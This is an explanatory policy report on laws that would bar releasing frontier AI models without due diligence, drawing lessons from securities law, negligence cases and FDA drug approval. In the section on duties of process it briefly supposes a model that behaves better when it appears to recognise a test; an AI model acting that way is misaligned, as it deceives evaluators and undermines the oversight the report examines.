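# Laws that bar the deployment of powerful AI without due diligence, and what drug, aircraft and nuclear regulation teach about writing them

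## What a law barring deployment without due diligence must specify

Laws that bar deployment without due diligence make it illegal to release a product until its maker has investigated its dangers and taken precautions against them. Several industries have long worked under such laws. In the United States, a government agency must examine the evidence and give its approval before anyone may sell a new drug or run a nuclear power plant. Since 2023, legislators, AI companies and researchers have argued over whether similar laws should cover the most capable AI models. Under what conditions should releasing one be illegal?

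In the United States, the decision whether to deploy a model has so far rested largely with its developer. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws in software, and gave access only to a limited number of vetted organisations. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, points out that no authority could have compelled that choice, and that another company might have chosen differently for commercial reasons.

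### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a highly capable foundation model (a model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The word "could" matters because precautions have to start before anyone knows what the model can do. But it also makes the definition hard to enforce, and the paper concedes that the definition is not precise enough for regulation.

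Legislators have therefore mostly turned to a compute threshold, a number of training operations above which the law applies. American bills usually set it at 10^26 operations, while the European Union's heaviest duties start at 10^25. CSIS reports that, as of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that three models were above 10^26 and about fifteen were between the two figures. With a threshold, a company can tell early whether the law covers it, but compute measures danger only roughly, because better data or algorithms can give a smaller model the same abilities.

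Deployment means making a model available to people outside the company, while the company's own use of the model is internal use. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition excludes giving a model to a third party mainly for development or evaluation. An outside laboratory could therefore test a model before the developer had "deployed" it, but releasing it to a few chosen customers would presumably count as deployment.

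A developer's safety framework is its written plan for identifying, measuring and reducing catastrophic risks. Recent American bills define a catastrophic risk, roughly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An independent evaluator is an organisation, separate from both developer and regulator, that tests models or audits the developer.

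### Four legal forms

Lawmakers have four main ways of attaching conditions to release. They differ in who judges the model, and when.

Approval regulation keeps a product off the market until a government body has seen the required evidence and given permission. American drug law is the standard example. The manufacturer tests the drug, the agency reviews the results, and sales begin only if the agency approves.

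Under self-certification, the developer decides whether its own model meets a standard set by statute, and answers for that decision later to a court or an attorney general. The statute might, for example, forbid the release of any model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. An early version of New York's RAISE Act contained such a ban, but legislators removed it before the final version.

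A framework law requires the developer to write a safety framework, publish it and follow it, but does not set a level of safety in the statute. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires this of large developers. The weakness is that a company can comply by writing and following a lax framework, unless a regulator sets minimum contents.

Under a law that relies on emergency orders, a developer may release a model without approval, but the government may stop or restrict the model if it finds it dangerous. The FRONTIER Act would give the US Secretary of Commerce this power over models that present an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The power would also cover models still in development or in internal use, so an order would usually, but not always, come after release.

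One statute can combine several forms. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would require a published framework and create the emergency power. Most approval regimes also let the agency withdraw its approval.

### The questions every such law answers

Whichever form it takes, a law of this kind has to settle seven things, in its text or by default:

1. Who is covered?
2. Which act triggers the duty: training, internal use, release, or a later change to the model?
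3. What evidence must the developer produce?
4. By what standard is that evidence enough?
5. Who decides, and who bears the burden of proof?
6. What happens if the regulator does nothing?
7. What duties and powers follow release?

Coverage rarely depends on compute alone. Several American bills add a test of the company's revenue or spending to spare small developers. A drafter must also decide which parts of the supply chain to cover. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have placed duties on developers, operators of computing clusters and auditors. The later California and New York laws bind only developers.

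A law must specify when its requirements begin, and that point is hard to choose for AI. Release works well for drugs, since a drug in a warehouse harms nobody. Anderljung and colleagues argued that AI models differ, partly because thieves can take a model before its release. Developers also use models internally and let paid testers work with them, which blurs the line between development and deployment. Some models may never go on sale, because the developer prefers to sell what they produce. A limited release can also become a wide one. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied, and within a week users had posted the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on multiple websites. A law that applied only from public release would miss some of these cases, but one that applied from training would burden research, including safety research, and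 would have to rely on evidence about a model that does not yet exist.

As evidence, the 2023 paper mainly called for assessments of which dangerous capabilities a model has and how reliably it does what its users and developer intend. Test results alone do not establish whether release is justified. One proposed way to make that judgment is to use a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports growing interest in using safety cases to justify deployment, but treats their suitability for such a fast-changing technology as an open question.

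The law must also set a standard for how safe is safe enough. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer has reduced catastrophic risk sufficiently when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh the remaining risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. A duty of care instead requires the developer to act as a careful developer would. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft in which Senate negotiators had included such a duty. The two standards can give different results. Weighing benefits against risks may allow a very useful model to carry more risk than a trivial one. A company could meet a duty of care by taking every customary precaution and still release a dangerous model if those precautions are poor.

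Either standard also needs a baseline. Anderljung and colleagues would count a capability as dangerous only if the risk of harm is significantly higher with access to the model than without it. The FRONTIER Act similarly excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible in much the same form.

The burden of proof may matter more than the wording of the standard, because evidence about AI models is often inconclusive. Doubt keeps a model off the market when its developer needs approval, but tends to leave it on the market when the government has to use an emergency power to stop it. If a developer challenged an order under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would have to justify the order at a hearing. Whoever decides also needs staff who understand the models. Without them, according to the 2023 paper, the regulator depends on the industry for its information, which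 increases the risk of regulatory capture (an agency coming to serve the companies it oversees).

A law must specify what happens if the regulator doesn't act in time, a point that is easy to overlook, and two bills from the autumn of 2026 handle it in opposite ways. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a covered model, with a possible 30 more, and would let the developer go ahead if the government failed to finish in time, which is known as deemed approval. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would instead halt work on covered advanced systems, and keep unreleased ones off the market, until a new federal department was fully staffed and had set the required safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence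 ban*. If the agencies were overstretched, the first bill would therefore allow release without a completed review, while the second would keep work halted, possibly for a long time.

Due diligence must continue after release, because users find new ways to draw abilities out of a model and developers keep modifying it. The 2023 paper recommended that developers repeat their risk assessments when significant new information appears. To require this, a law must define how large a modification requires a new assessment and grant the power to act on the results.

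### From the licensing calls of 2023 to the bills of 2026

The American debate took shape at a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed a new agency that would license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke those licences. He also wanted independent audits and specific tests that a model must pass before deployment. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, asked for a safety review before widespread deployment, like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) conducts for drugs. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, he said of a product going to a hundred million people that "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it." He wanted the developer to present a safety case showing why the benefits outweigh the harms.

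Altman's proposal was narrower than it sounded. His written statement in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023) referred to "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a threshold of capabilities, and registration is a much weaker requirement than a licence. When Senator Mazie Hirono said she could not picture a scheme that would cover so vast a technology, he replied that he meant systems that might come as the industry approached artificial general intelligence, not current models. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed and wanted rules for particular uses of AI, with stricter rules for riskier uses, rather than rules for the underlying technology.

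*Frontier AI Regulation*, whose many contributors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, made the fuller argument later that year. It argues for government involvement because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is widely used, and models spread quickly. The paper then sets out ways of securing compliance, starting with the least severe. The first is voluntary certification, which it judged probably insufficient for frontier models. The second is a supervisory authority that can demand information, name offenders and fine them. Licensing is the most severe because it is meant to prevent breaches rather than punish them afterwards.

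"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" compares a deployment licence to drug regulation. For a development licence, it cites experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate even for test flights, and the federal rules on who may hold dangerous pathogens. But it supports licensing only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches look inadequate, and says licensing might be excessive for the models of 2023. It also warns that rules could become fixed too early and could favour established companies. Because of these reservations, both critics and supporters of licensing can cite the paper.

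Political support for licensing fell away over the next two years. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and in 2025 the Trump administration made deregulation its policy. When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he urged the country to keep doing what had worked and avoid "a silly mistake". Fortune (2025) called his testimony "worlds away" from his 2023 appearance. Disclosure laws survived at state level, but bans on deployment failed, which CSIS attributes to industry opposition and a concern that the bans were too prescriptive. In Congress, however, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a mandatory testing programme at the Department of Energy in September 2025. Biometric Update reported that their proposal would have made deployment conditional on compliance.

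Mythos brought the question back in the spring of 2026. The White House briefly explored government review before release, but settled for a voluntary scheme in a June executive order that expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Members of Congress went further. On 23 July the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026) announced the FRONTIER Act. The same day, Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) described a separate proposal to let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down in certain emergencies. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains that the September bill to ban superintelligence would revive approval in its strictest form, requiring government authorisation to develop advanced models and further approval to deploy them.

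These were all still proposals in mid-November 2026. By then, Democrats had won majorities in the next Congress in the midterm elections, while the president was a Republican. In its briefing *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for frontier model legislation and sees some bipartisan openings, but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

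## What due diligence means in law: securities offerings and the duty of care

Due diligence has its most settled legal meaning in the US Securities Act of 1933, which governs the sale of new shares and bonds to the public. The phrase does not appear in the act, as Judge Denise Cote pointed out in *In Re WorldCom, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2004). Lawyers use it for a defence the act gives to people who helped to sell securities on false information, who escape liability if they can prove that they investigated first. Much of the rest of the law relies on the more general duty to take reasonable care. A law on AI models could take its standard of diligence from either.

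### How the Securities Act works

A company that wants to sell securities to the public first files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describing its business, its finances and how it will use the money. Section 5 of the Securities Act of 1933 (text on govinfo) makes it unlawful to sell a security through the mail or interstate commerce unless a registration statement is in effect. Some sales are exempt.

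Under Section 8, which appears in govinfo's *Title 15*, the registration statement takes effect on the twentieth day after filing, or sooner if the SEC agrees. If the company amends it in the meantime without the SEC's consent, the twenty days start again. The SEC can block a statement that looks incomplete or inaccurate on an important point, but it must give notice within ten days of filing and offer the company a hearing. If the SEC finds a falsehood later, it can issue a stop order that suspends the statement until the company corrects it, again after notice and a chance to be heard. The SEC may demand documents and question people under oath to decide whether a stop order is justified, and a refusal to cooperate is itself a ground for one.

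Formally, this is deemed approval, like the 30-day review in the American AI Security Act. In practice, companies seldom let the period run out. They usually file a standing amendment that postpones the effective date until the SEC's staff have finished their comments, since a company that went ahead sooner would risk a stop order. The SEC can also hold a statement back by opening a case before it takes effect. The Supreme Court concluded in the 1930s that notice of a stop-order hearing kept a pending statement from taking effect, according to the later appeals ruling in *Columbia General Investment Corporation v. Securities and Exchange Commission*.

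Section 11, reproduced in OpenJurist's *15 USC 77k*, lets buyers sue if any part of the registration statement was untrue or misleading on a material point when the statement took effect. The people they may sue include everyone who signed it, every director, the accountants who certified figures in it, and the underwriters, which are the investment banks that buy the securities from the company and resell them. Buyers don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them.

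The company itself, which the act calls the issuer, has no due diligence defence. However careful it was, it is liable for a false statement, unless it can show that the securities lost value for some other reason. The other defendants can defend themselves in one of two ways, depending on the part of the statement at issue:

- **Parts that rest on an expert's authority, such as audited accounts.** The defendant must prove that he did not believe they were false and had no reasonable ground to believe it.
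- **Everything else.** The defendant must prove that he made a reasonable investigation, that he then had reasonable ground to believe the statement was true, and that he did believe it.

In both cases the measure of reasonableness is the care of "a prudent man in the management of his own property".

The act requires companies to make accurate disclosures and leaves buyers to judge the quality of the investment. A company may sell a very risky bond if it describes the risk honestly. A law that copied this for AI would require a developer to describe a model's dangers accurately and would then let it release the model. This arrangement is reasonable for investors, who can read the prospectus (the part of the statement meant for them) and decide not to buy, but it is a poor one for the victims of an attack that a model made possible, because they never chose to take the risk.

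### What the courts required: BarChris

For 35 years, nobody knew exactly what counted as a reasonable investigation. The federal trial court in Manhattan was the first to work it out, in a case about a builder of bowling alleys. Wyant and Smith (1968), in *BarChris*, wrote that the decision gave people involved in public offerings their first ascertainable guidelines.

BarChris's reported sales rose from about $800,000 in 1956 to more than $9 million in 1960, but it had to pay for construction long before its customers paid in full, so it constantly needed cash. According to McLean (1968), in *Escott v. BarChris Construction Corporation*, the company filed a registration statement for a bond issue on 30 March 1961 and amended it twice, and the statement took effect on 16 May, the day of the second amendment. The statement put the company's order book at $6.9 million, about $4.5 million too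 high. It also failed to disclose that more than $1 million of the proceeds would be used for purposes such as paying old debts.

Judge McLean did not treat every error as a breach. The prospectus overstated 1960 sales as $9.17 million instead of $8.51 million, but he thought an investor attracted by the company's growth would not have cared. On the errors that did matter, no director or signer proved the defence for the unaudited parts of the statement. Some of them had known the truth, but the findings about those who had not are more useful for drafting a diligence law.

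Auslander, a banker, joined the board a month before the sale. He had asked BarChris's banks about the company and heard good reports, and two of its executives assured him that the prospectus was correct. He signed without reading the final version. McLean held that a prudent man would not act in an important matter on the word of comparative strangers, and that being new to the board did not excuse Auslander.

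Grant, a lawyer and director, had drafted the registration statement. Judge McLean found that Grant honestly believed it and that the company's officers had misled him. Grant still lost, because he had never asked to see the contracts behind the order book or looked at the treasurer's notes of meetings for which nobody had written up minutes. He had even accepted the treasurer's word that BarChris had paid the bill from Grant's own law firm, which it had not. The court did not expect him to audit the company, but it did expect him to check what people told him against the written record where he could easily do so.

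The underwriters had done more than most. Their lead bank read industry reports, made inquiries of BarChris's banks, held long meetings on successive drafts, and asked sensible questions. It still fell short of due diligence because it accepted management's answers without checking them. In a passage of the ruling that Cote quotes, McLean reasoned that making underwriters liable would give investors no additional protection if underwriters could take management's statements at face value.

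An AI developer's safety team, or an independent evaluator, could easily end up in the lead bank's position. An evaluator that only interviews the engineers and reads the developer's own test summary hasn't verified what it was told. To satisfy McLean, it would also have to look at the test logs or rerun some of the tests.

### Warning signs and time pressure: WorldCom

The telecommunications company WorldCom sold bonds in 2000 and 2001 while its executives were manipulating its accounts. It went bankrupt in 2002. WorldCom later restated its accounts, with about $76 billion in adjustments that reduced its net worth from a reported $50 billion to minus $20 billion. Bondholders sued the underwriters, who asked Cote to rule without a trial that they were not liable. They said they had relied on the company's auditor, Arthur Andersen, which WorldCom's management had also deceived.

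Cote distinguished Andersen's full annual audits from its "comfort letters" about the unaudited quarterly figures. The underwriters could in principle rely on the audits, since the act treats an audit as an expert's opinion. They could not rely in the same way on the comfort letters, because an auditor writes such a letter after a much lighter review, so they needed to investigate the quarterly figures themselves. The same distinction would apply to AI evaluations. A few days of limited access to a model supports something closer to a comfort letter than an audit, and a statute would have to specify how much work an evaluator must do before a developer may rely on the result.

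Even a full audit does not protect an underwriter who has seen a red flag, which Cote defined broadly as any information that removes a defendant's confidence in the audited figures, whether or not it points to fraud. For the 2000 offering, the bondholders cited WorldCom's largest expense, the cost of carrying traffic on other companies' networks. WorldCom reported spending a significantly lower share of its revenue on this than its two closest competitors did. The banks replied that the figures were public and that nobody else had inferred fraud from them. Cote held that the banks still had a duty to apply their own expertise, and left a jury to decide whether the gap should have made them look further.

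Her survey of earlier cases includes an example of an adequate response. Underwriters of the software company Toolworks found a memorandum suggesting that the company had backdated a sales contract. They demanded an explanation from the auditor, obtained written confirmation of particular contracts, and asked other accounting firms whether the accounting method was sound. The appeals court found that investigation reasonable. But when the same company reported $7 million of large late sales, the underwriters did little more than accept its assurances, and the court sent that part of the case back for trial.

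The underwriters' side also complained that there was too little time to investigate. Since the 1980s, large companies had been able to register securities in advance, then pick a bank and sell within hours. Several academics cited in the ruling doubted that anyone could investigate seriously in that time, and bankers had warned regulators that issuers would favour banks willing to do less. The SEC answered that banks should study likely clients continuously, and that no underwriter has to proceed before finishing its due diligence. It expressly refused to consider competitive pressure when judging what is reasonable. A developer racing a rival to release a model would presumably get the same answer under a statute modelled on section 11.

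Cote largely refused the banks' request in December 2004, but no jury decided whether they had been diligent. Litigation 2005's *Breaking The Banks* (2005) reports that 14 banks agreed to pay nearly $3 billion before jury selection. Settlements like these are one reason there is still little case law on the due diligence defence. Cote herself remarked on how few rulings there were seven decades after Congress wrote the defence, so a new AI statute with similar wording might leave companies unsure for years what diligence requires.

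### Reasonable care and the Learned Hand formula

Courts regard the duty to investigate under section 11 as a negligence standard. Negligence law requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others, meaning the care that a sensible person would take in the same circumstances. In an ordinary negligence case, the victim must prove that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm. Under section 11, defendants must instead prove that they were careful. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have written a duty of reasonable care into a statute on AI models.

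The federal judge Learned Hand made the best-known attempt to define reasonable care precisely in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man in charge was ashore, and Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. He wrote that the answer depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of the precaution (B). Omitting the precaution is negligent if B is less than P multiplied by L. If a precaution only reduces the risk, P is the reduction in probability it brings.

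Suppose a developer could spend $2 million on extra tests of a model to guard against an attack that would cause $1 billion of damage. If the tests and the resulting fixes would cut the chance of that attack from 0.5% to 0.1%, they would reduce the expected damage by 0.4% of $1 billion, or $4 million. That is more than they cost, so skipping them is unreasonable. If they would cut the chance by only 0.01 percentage points, they would reduce the expected damage by $100,000, and the law does not require them.

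The dividing line in this example is a reduction of 0.2 percentage points, and nobody can measure the risk from a new AI model that finely. To be 95% confident from experience alone that the chance of disaster per release was below 0.5%, a developer would need about 600 disaster-free releases of models that were all alike. Only a handful of frontier models exist, and each differs from the last. Experts can estimate the risk instead, but two honest experts could easily differ by a factor of ten, which is enough to reverse the result. The size of the loss is also uncertain. If the worst plausible attack would cost $50 billion, even the smaller reduction is worth $5 million and the tests become obligatory.

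In *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949), Hand called attempts to quantify the factors in his formula illusory, and thought they served at most to show which factor decided a case. For AI models, that factor will usually be the probability of harm. In practice, courts ask whether the harm was foreseeable, what experts recommend and what other firms do.

However, common practice in an industry does not settle whether a firm took enough care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs were towing barges of coal up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank a barge from each tow. Neither tug had a working radio. With one, the masters would have heard the storm warnings and taken shelter. The owner argued that most tugs carried no radio. Hand rejected this defence because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device, and courts ultimately decide what care requires.

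The case matters for a young industry with few firms, where custom may be no more than what two or three competitors find convenient. If every developer allowed its testers only a week, a court could still find a week unreasonable. But the case has limited reach, because the radios were cheap, worked, and would have carried the warning. Someone suing an AI developer would have to identify a test that the developer could have run and that would probably have revealed the danger.

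### Duties of process and duties of result

A law can require a developer to investigate properly, which is a duty of process, or require the model to be safe enough however well the developer investigated, which is a duty of result. The Securities Act contains both, since an issuer is liable for a false statement while a director is liable only if he was also careless. Negligence law mainly imposes a duty of process, so a disaster does not prove that the developer was careless, and a developer that skipped obvious tests was careless even if the model turned out harmless.

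Under a duty of process, the developer would have to test for the dangers that experts regard as plausible, try as hard to draw out harmful abilities as a determined user would, and give evaluators enough access to verify its claims. It would also have to investigate anything odd. For instance, if a model behaved better when it appeared to recognise a test, the developer could no longer accept good test results without further checks. It would need to keep records, because a court may examine its choices years later. Business Law Today warns that courts reviewing underwriters' investigations often underappreciate the range and complexity of the judgments involved, and AI developers could expect the same difficulty.

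A duty of result would instead require the developer to show that the remaining risk was below some level, stated either as a number or in a phrase such as the "adequate protection" that US law requires of nuclear reactors. Running every known test would not be enough if the tests could not show that the risk was that low.

The two duties differ most when a careful investigation is inconclusive. The developer has met a duty of process and may release the model, but if it bears the burden of proof, it has not met a duty of result. A duty of process is easier for a court to apply, because documents and witnesses can show what a company did. But a company can investigate thoroughly with poor instruments and learn very little.

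A drafter could combine the two by adapting the defence in section 11. The developer would have to prove that, after a reasonable investigation, it had reasonable ground to believe that the model was acceptably safe, and did believe it. Even after a flawless investigation, the developer could not lawfully release the model if the test results were alarming or too thin to support that belief. The statute would still have to define "acceptably safe", but a court could decide whether the evidence justified the developer's confidence without knowing the true probability of a disaster.

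## How the United States approves drugs before sale

American drug law requires the FDA to agree that a new drug is safe and does what its label claims before anyone may sell it, whereas the Securities Act requires only honest disclosure. Congress built this regime in two steps, in 1938 and 1962, and the second changed what happens when the agency is slow or undecided.

### From seizing bad drugs to approving new ones

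In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections, as a liquid. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity, and sent out 633 shipments (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). More than 100 people in 15 states died, many of them children with sore throats. A few animal tests or a search of the medical journals would have revealed the danger.

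Selling an untested poison was legal, so the FDA could seize the product only because the company had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. If the label had said "solution", the agency would have had no power to recover it. Almost all of the agency's 239 inspectors and chemists traced bottles through salesmen, pharmacies and patients, and they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. They could do this because each bottle was a physical object in one place, whereas no agency could recover an AI model after users had copied its weights.

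The US Congress (1938) responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Before selling a new drug, a company now had to file an application with full reports of its safety tests. The application took effect on the sixtieth day unless the government postponed or refused it, a system of deemed approval. But the government could refuse an application because the tests were inadequate or failed to show that the drug was safe, without having to prove that the drug was dangerous. *Elixirs, diluents*, a history of the episode, describes how the FDA changed from a policing agency that mainly confiscated adulterated drugs into one that increasingly oversaw the evaluation of new ones.

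Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors abroad widely prescribed for morning sickness, exposed the weakness of the 60-day rule. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA medical officer, received the American application in 1960. UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* reports that she later recalled it was "just too positive". The drug was already on sale in dozens of countries and the company pressed her constantly, but she refused to approve it without scientifically reliable evidence, according to the FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*. Each time she found the application incomplete, the company had to resubmit it and the 60 days began again. About a year later, researchers in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects.

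Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children in 46 countries, but only an estimated 17 in the United States, according to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*. Some of the 17 children's mothers had obtained the drug overseas, but others had received it from American doctors through a gap in the 1938 Act, which exempted drugs that qualified experts were investigating. Companies routinely sent doctors new medicines to try on patients, according to Clarke's *50 Years Ago*. About 20,000 American patients took thalidomide in what *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* calls an unregulated clinical trial. An AI law that exempted releases to "testers" could leave a similar gap.

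Congress closed this gap and changed the default in US Congress' *Drug Amendments of 1962* (1962):

| | 1938 Act | After the 1962 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| What the company must show | The drug is safe | The drug is safe and effective |
| If the agency does nothing | Sales may begin after 60 days | Sales may not begin |
| Time for review | 60 days, or up to 180 if the agency postpones | 180 days, or longer if the company agrees |
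| Before human trials | Few conditions | The agency may demand earlier tests, including on animals, and patients must usually consent |
| Safety ground for stopping sales later | New evidence shows that the drug is unsafe | New evidence shows that it is unsafe, or no longer supports the finding that it is safe |

The 1962 change also shifted the burden of proof. Under the 1938 Act, the government had to show that a drug was dangerous to remove it from sale. Since 1962, at least formally, it has needed only new evidence that leaves the drug's safety in doubt.

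Congress treated drugs already on the market as approved and gave their manufacturers two years to develop evidence that they worked, according to the Supreme Court's 1973 opinion on FindLaw. The FDA then reviewed the drugs with help from the National Academy of Sciences. By 1984 it had finished reviewing 3,443 products and found 1,051 of them ineffective, although doctors had been prescribing them for decades.

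### How a drug reaches the market today

A company first tests a new drug in the laboratory and usually in animals. It then sends the FDA the results and a plan for testing the drug on people. Under the current statute, the US Code's *New drugs*, the trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives them. The agency can block the trial during that period, or stop it later, by imposing a clinical hold, for example because the drug poses an unreasonable risk to participants. If the FDA does not act, the company may therefore run the trial but may not sell the drug. This difference makes sense because a trial exposes a limited number of people, who have usually consented and are under medical supervision.

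Human trials normally run in three phases:

1. Phase 1 gives the drug to perhaps 20 to 80 people, often healthy volunteers, to learn how the body handles it and which doses people tolerate.
2. Phase 2 looks for early signs of benefit and common side effects in up to several hundred patients.
3. Phase 3 usually compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to several thousand patients.

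Only about one in ten drugs that enter phase 1 is eventually approved, although each looked promising enough for a company to pay for the trials.

Before the main trials, a company can ask the FDA to agree in writing on their design and size. Once testing has begun, the FDA can change the agreement without the company's consent only if it identifies a substantial scientific issue essential to judging the drug. The company therefore knows in advance what evidence the agency wants.

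The application for approval contains full reports of the investigations, a description of how the company makes the drug, and the proposed label. The FDA must refuse it on any of several grounds. Some concern manufacturing, patents or misleading labels, but four concern the evidence for safety and effectiveness:

- The company did not run adequate safety tests by all reasonably applicable methods.
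- The results show that the drug is unsafe, or do not show that it is safe.
- The agency has too little information to tell whether the drug is safe.
- There is no substantial evidence that the drug has the effect its label claims.

The requirement to use all reasonably applicable methods governs how a company tests its drug. The other three grounds concern what the tests show, so a company that has run every test still fails if the results are inconclusive. A federal appeals court confirmed in *Edison Pharmaceutical Company Inc v. Food and Drug Administration* that the company must show that its drug is safe and effective.

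The statute defines "substantial evidence" as adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts, from which such experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug works as labelled. Under FDA regulations, such an investigation needs a clear objective, a valid comparison group, a fair way of assigning patients to groups, precautions against bias, and a reliable measure of the outcome. Testimonials from doctors do not qualify, however many there are. The statute specifies the type of evidence but leaves the details to the FDA, which has changed its interpretation over time.

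The statute does not define "safe". In practice, the FDA asks whether the benefits outweigh the risks for the patients the label describes. Doctors and patients accept severe side effects from a drug for a deadly cancer, but not from a headache pill. Congress later told the agency to use a structured framework to weigh benefits and risks, but added that the framework doesn't change the criteria for approval.

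When the FDA decides against an application, it sends a complete response letter. The company can then request a hearing on whether there are grounds for refusal, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Refusal to approve an application* (2012). Most companies instead do more work and resubmit. If a company appeals to a court, the judges must accept the agency's factual findings when substantial evidence supports them.

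Since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies have paid for much of the review. The fee for a full application now exceeds $4 million. In return, the FDA commits to performance goals of ten months for a standard review and six for a priority review. For drugs with a new active ingredient, these periods start after a 60-day check that the application is complete. If the FDA misses a goal, the drug still can't be sold until the agency approves it.

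The fees drug companies pay fund the FDA's reviewers but may give the companies influence over them. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) objects that the agency must regularly present its budget to the companies it reviews. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which also studies the FDA as a model for AI, recommends mandatory industry fees to keep a regulator independent. A fee that Congress fixed permanently would give companies less leverage than the current drug fees, which the companies renegotiate every five years.

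### Early approval and duties after sale

In 1992 the FDA created accelerated approval for drugs against serious illnesses, because some patients cannot wait for a trial that measures survival. BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* explains that a drug's maker may rely on a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour shrinkage, which the agency expects to predict a real benefit. A later trial must confirm that benefit.

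Accelerated approval gives patients earlier access, but a drug that turns out not to work can stay on sale for years. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011 based on a surrogate. The confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the company contested withdrawal and the drug remained approved until April 2023. In late 2022, Congress simplified withdrawal and allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval. Surrogates are also common outside accelerated approval. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a study that found most approvals of adult cancer drugs over two decades were regular approvals for expanded uses, based on surrogates.

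The FDA can approve a drug on evidence from animals when human trials of its effectiveness would be unethical or infeasible, under rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016). The rules cover treatments for anthrax or nerve agents, for instance, because researchers cannot ethically expose volunteers to either. Assessing catastrophic risks from AI also requires indirect evidence, but regulators know much more about how well animal studies predict human reactions than about how well laboratory tests of a model predict a catastrophe.

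After approval, companies must keep records of adverse events and report them. The FDA can withdraw its approval after a hearing. If a drug poses an imminent hazard to public health, the Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend its approval at once and hold the hearing afterwards, but may not delegate this power.

### What the approval requirement costs and prevents

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case against the 1962 amendments. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), he found that the number of drugs with new active ingredients reaching the American market fell from about 40 a year before the amendments to about 16 a year after. He fitted a statistical model to the earlier years, using the size of the drug market, and it predicted that introductions would have stayed near their old level without the amendments. He also found little sign that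 the drugs introduced after 1962 were better, and estimated that consumers suffered a net loss equal to several per cent of their spending on drugs.

Critics replied that introductions of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, so the amendments could not explain the whole decline. Counting new drugs also gives a minor variation the same weight as a major advance. Peltzman inferred the value of drugs partly from how much people bought, although a third of the older products the FDA later reviewed proved ineffective. Defenders of the amendments, however, can't credit them with keeping thalidomide off the market, because Kelsey did that under the 1938 Act.

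Comparing countries can partly separate the effect of regulation from other causes of a decline in drug innovation. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. Researchers everywhere may have been running out of easy discoveries, but the larger American decline suggests that regulation also contributed.

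Other researchers measured the "drug lag", the delay before a drug sold abroad became available to Americans. *Introduction of New Therapeutic Drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (Wardell, 1973) compared the two markets from 1962 to 1971. For every new drug available only in the United States, about four were available only in Britain, and most of the drugs that reached both countries at different times came to Britain first. Such delays deprive patients of useful drugs, but they can also protect patients from drugs that prove harmful in other countries first. The heart drug practolol, which the FDA never approved, went on sale in Britain in 1970 and damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal linings before its maker withdrew it from general use.

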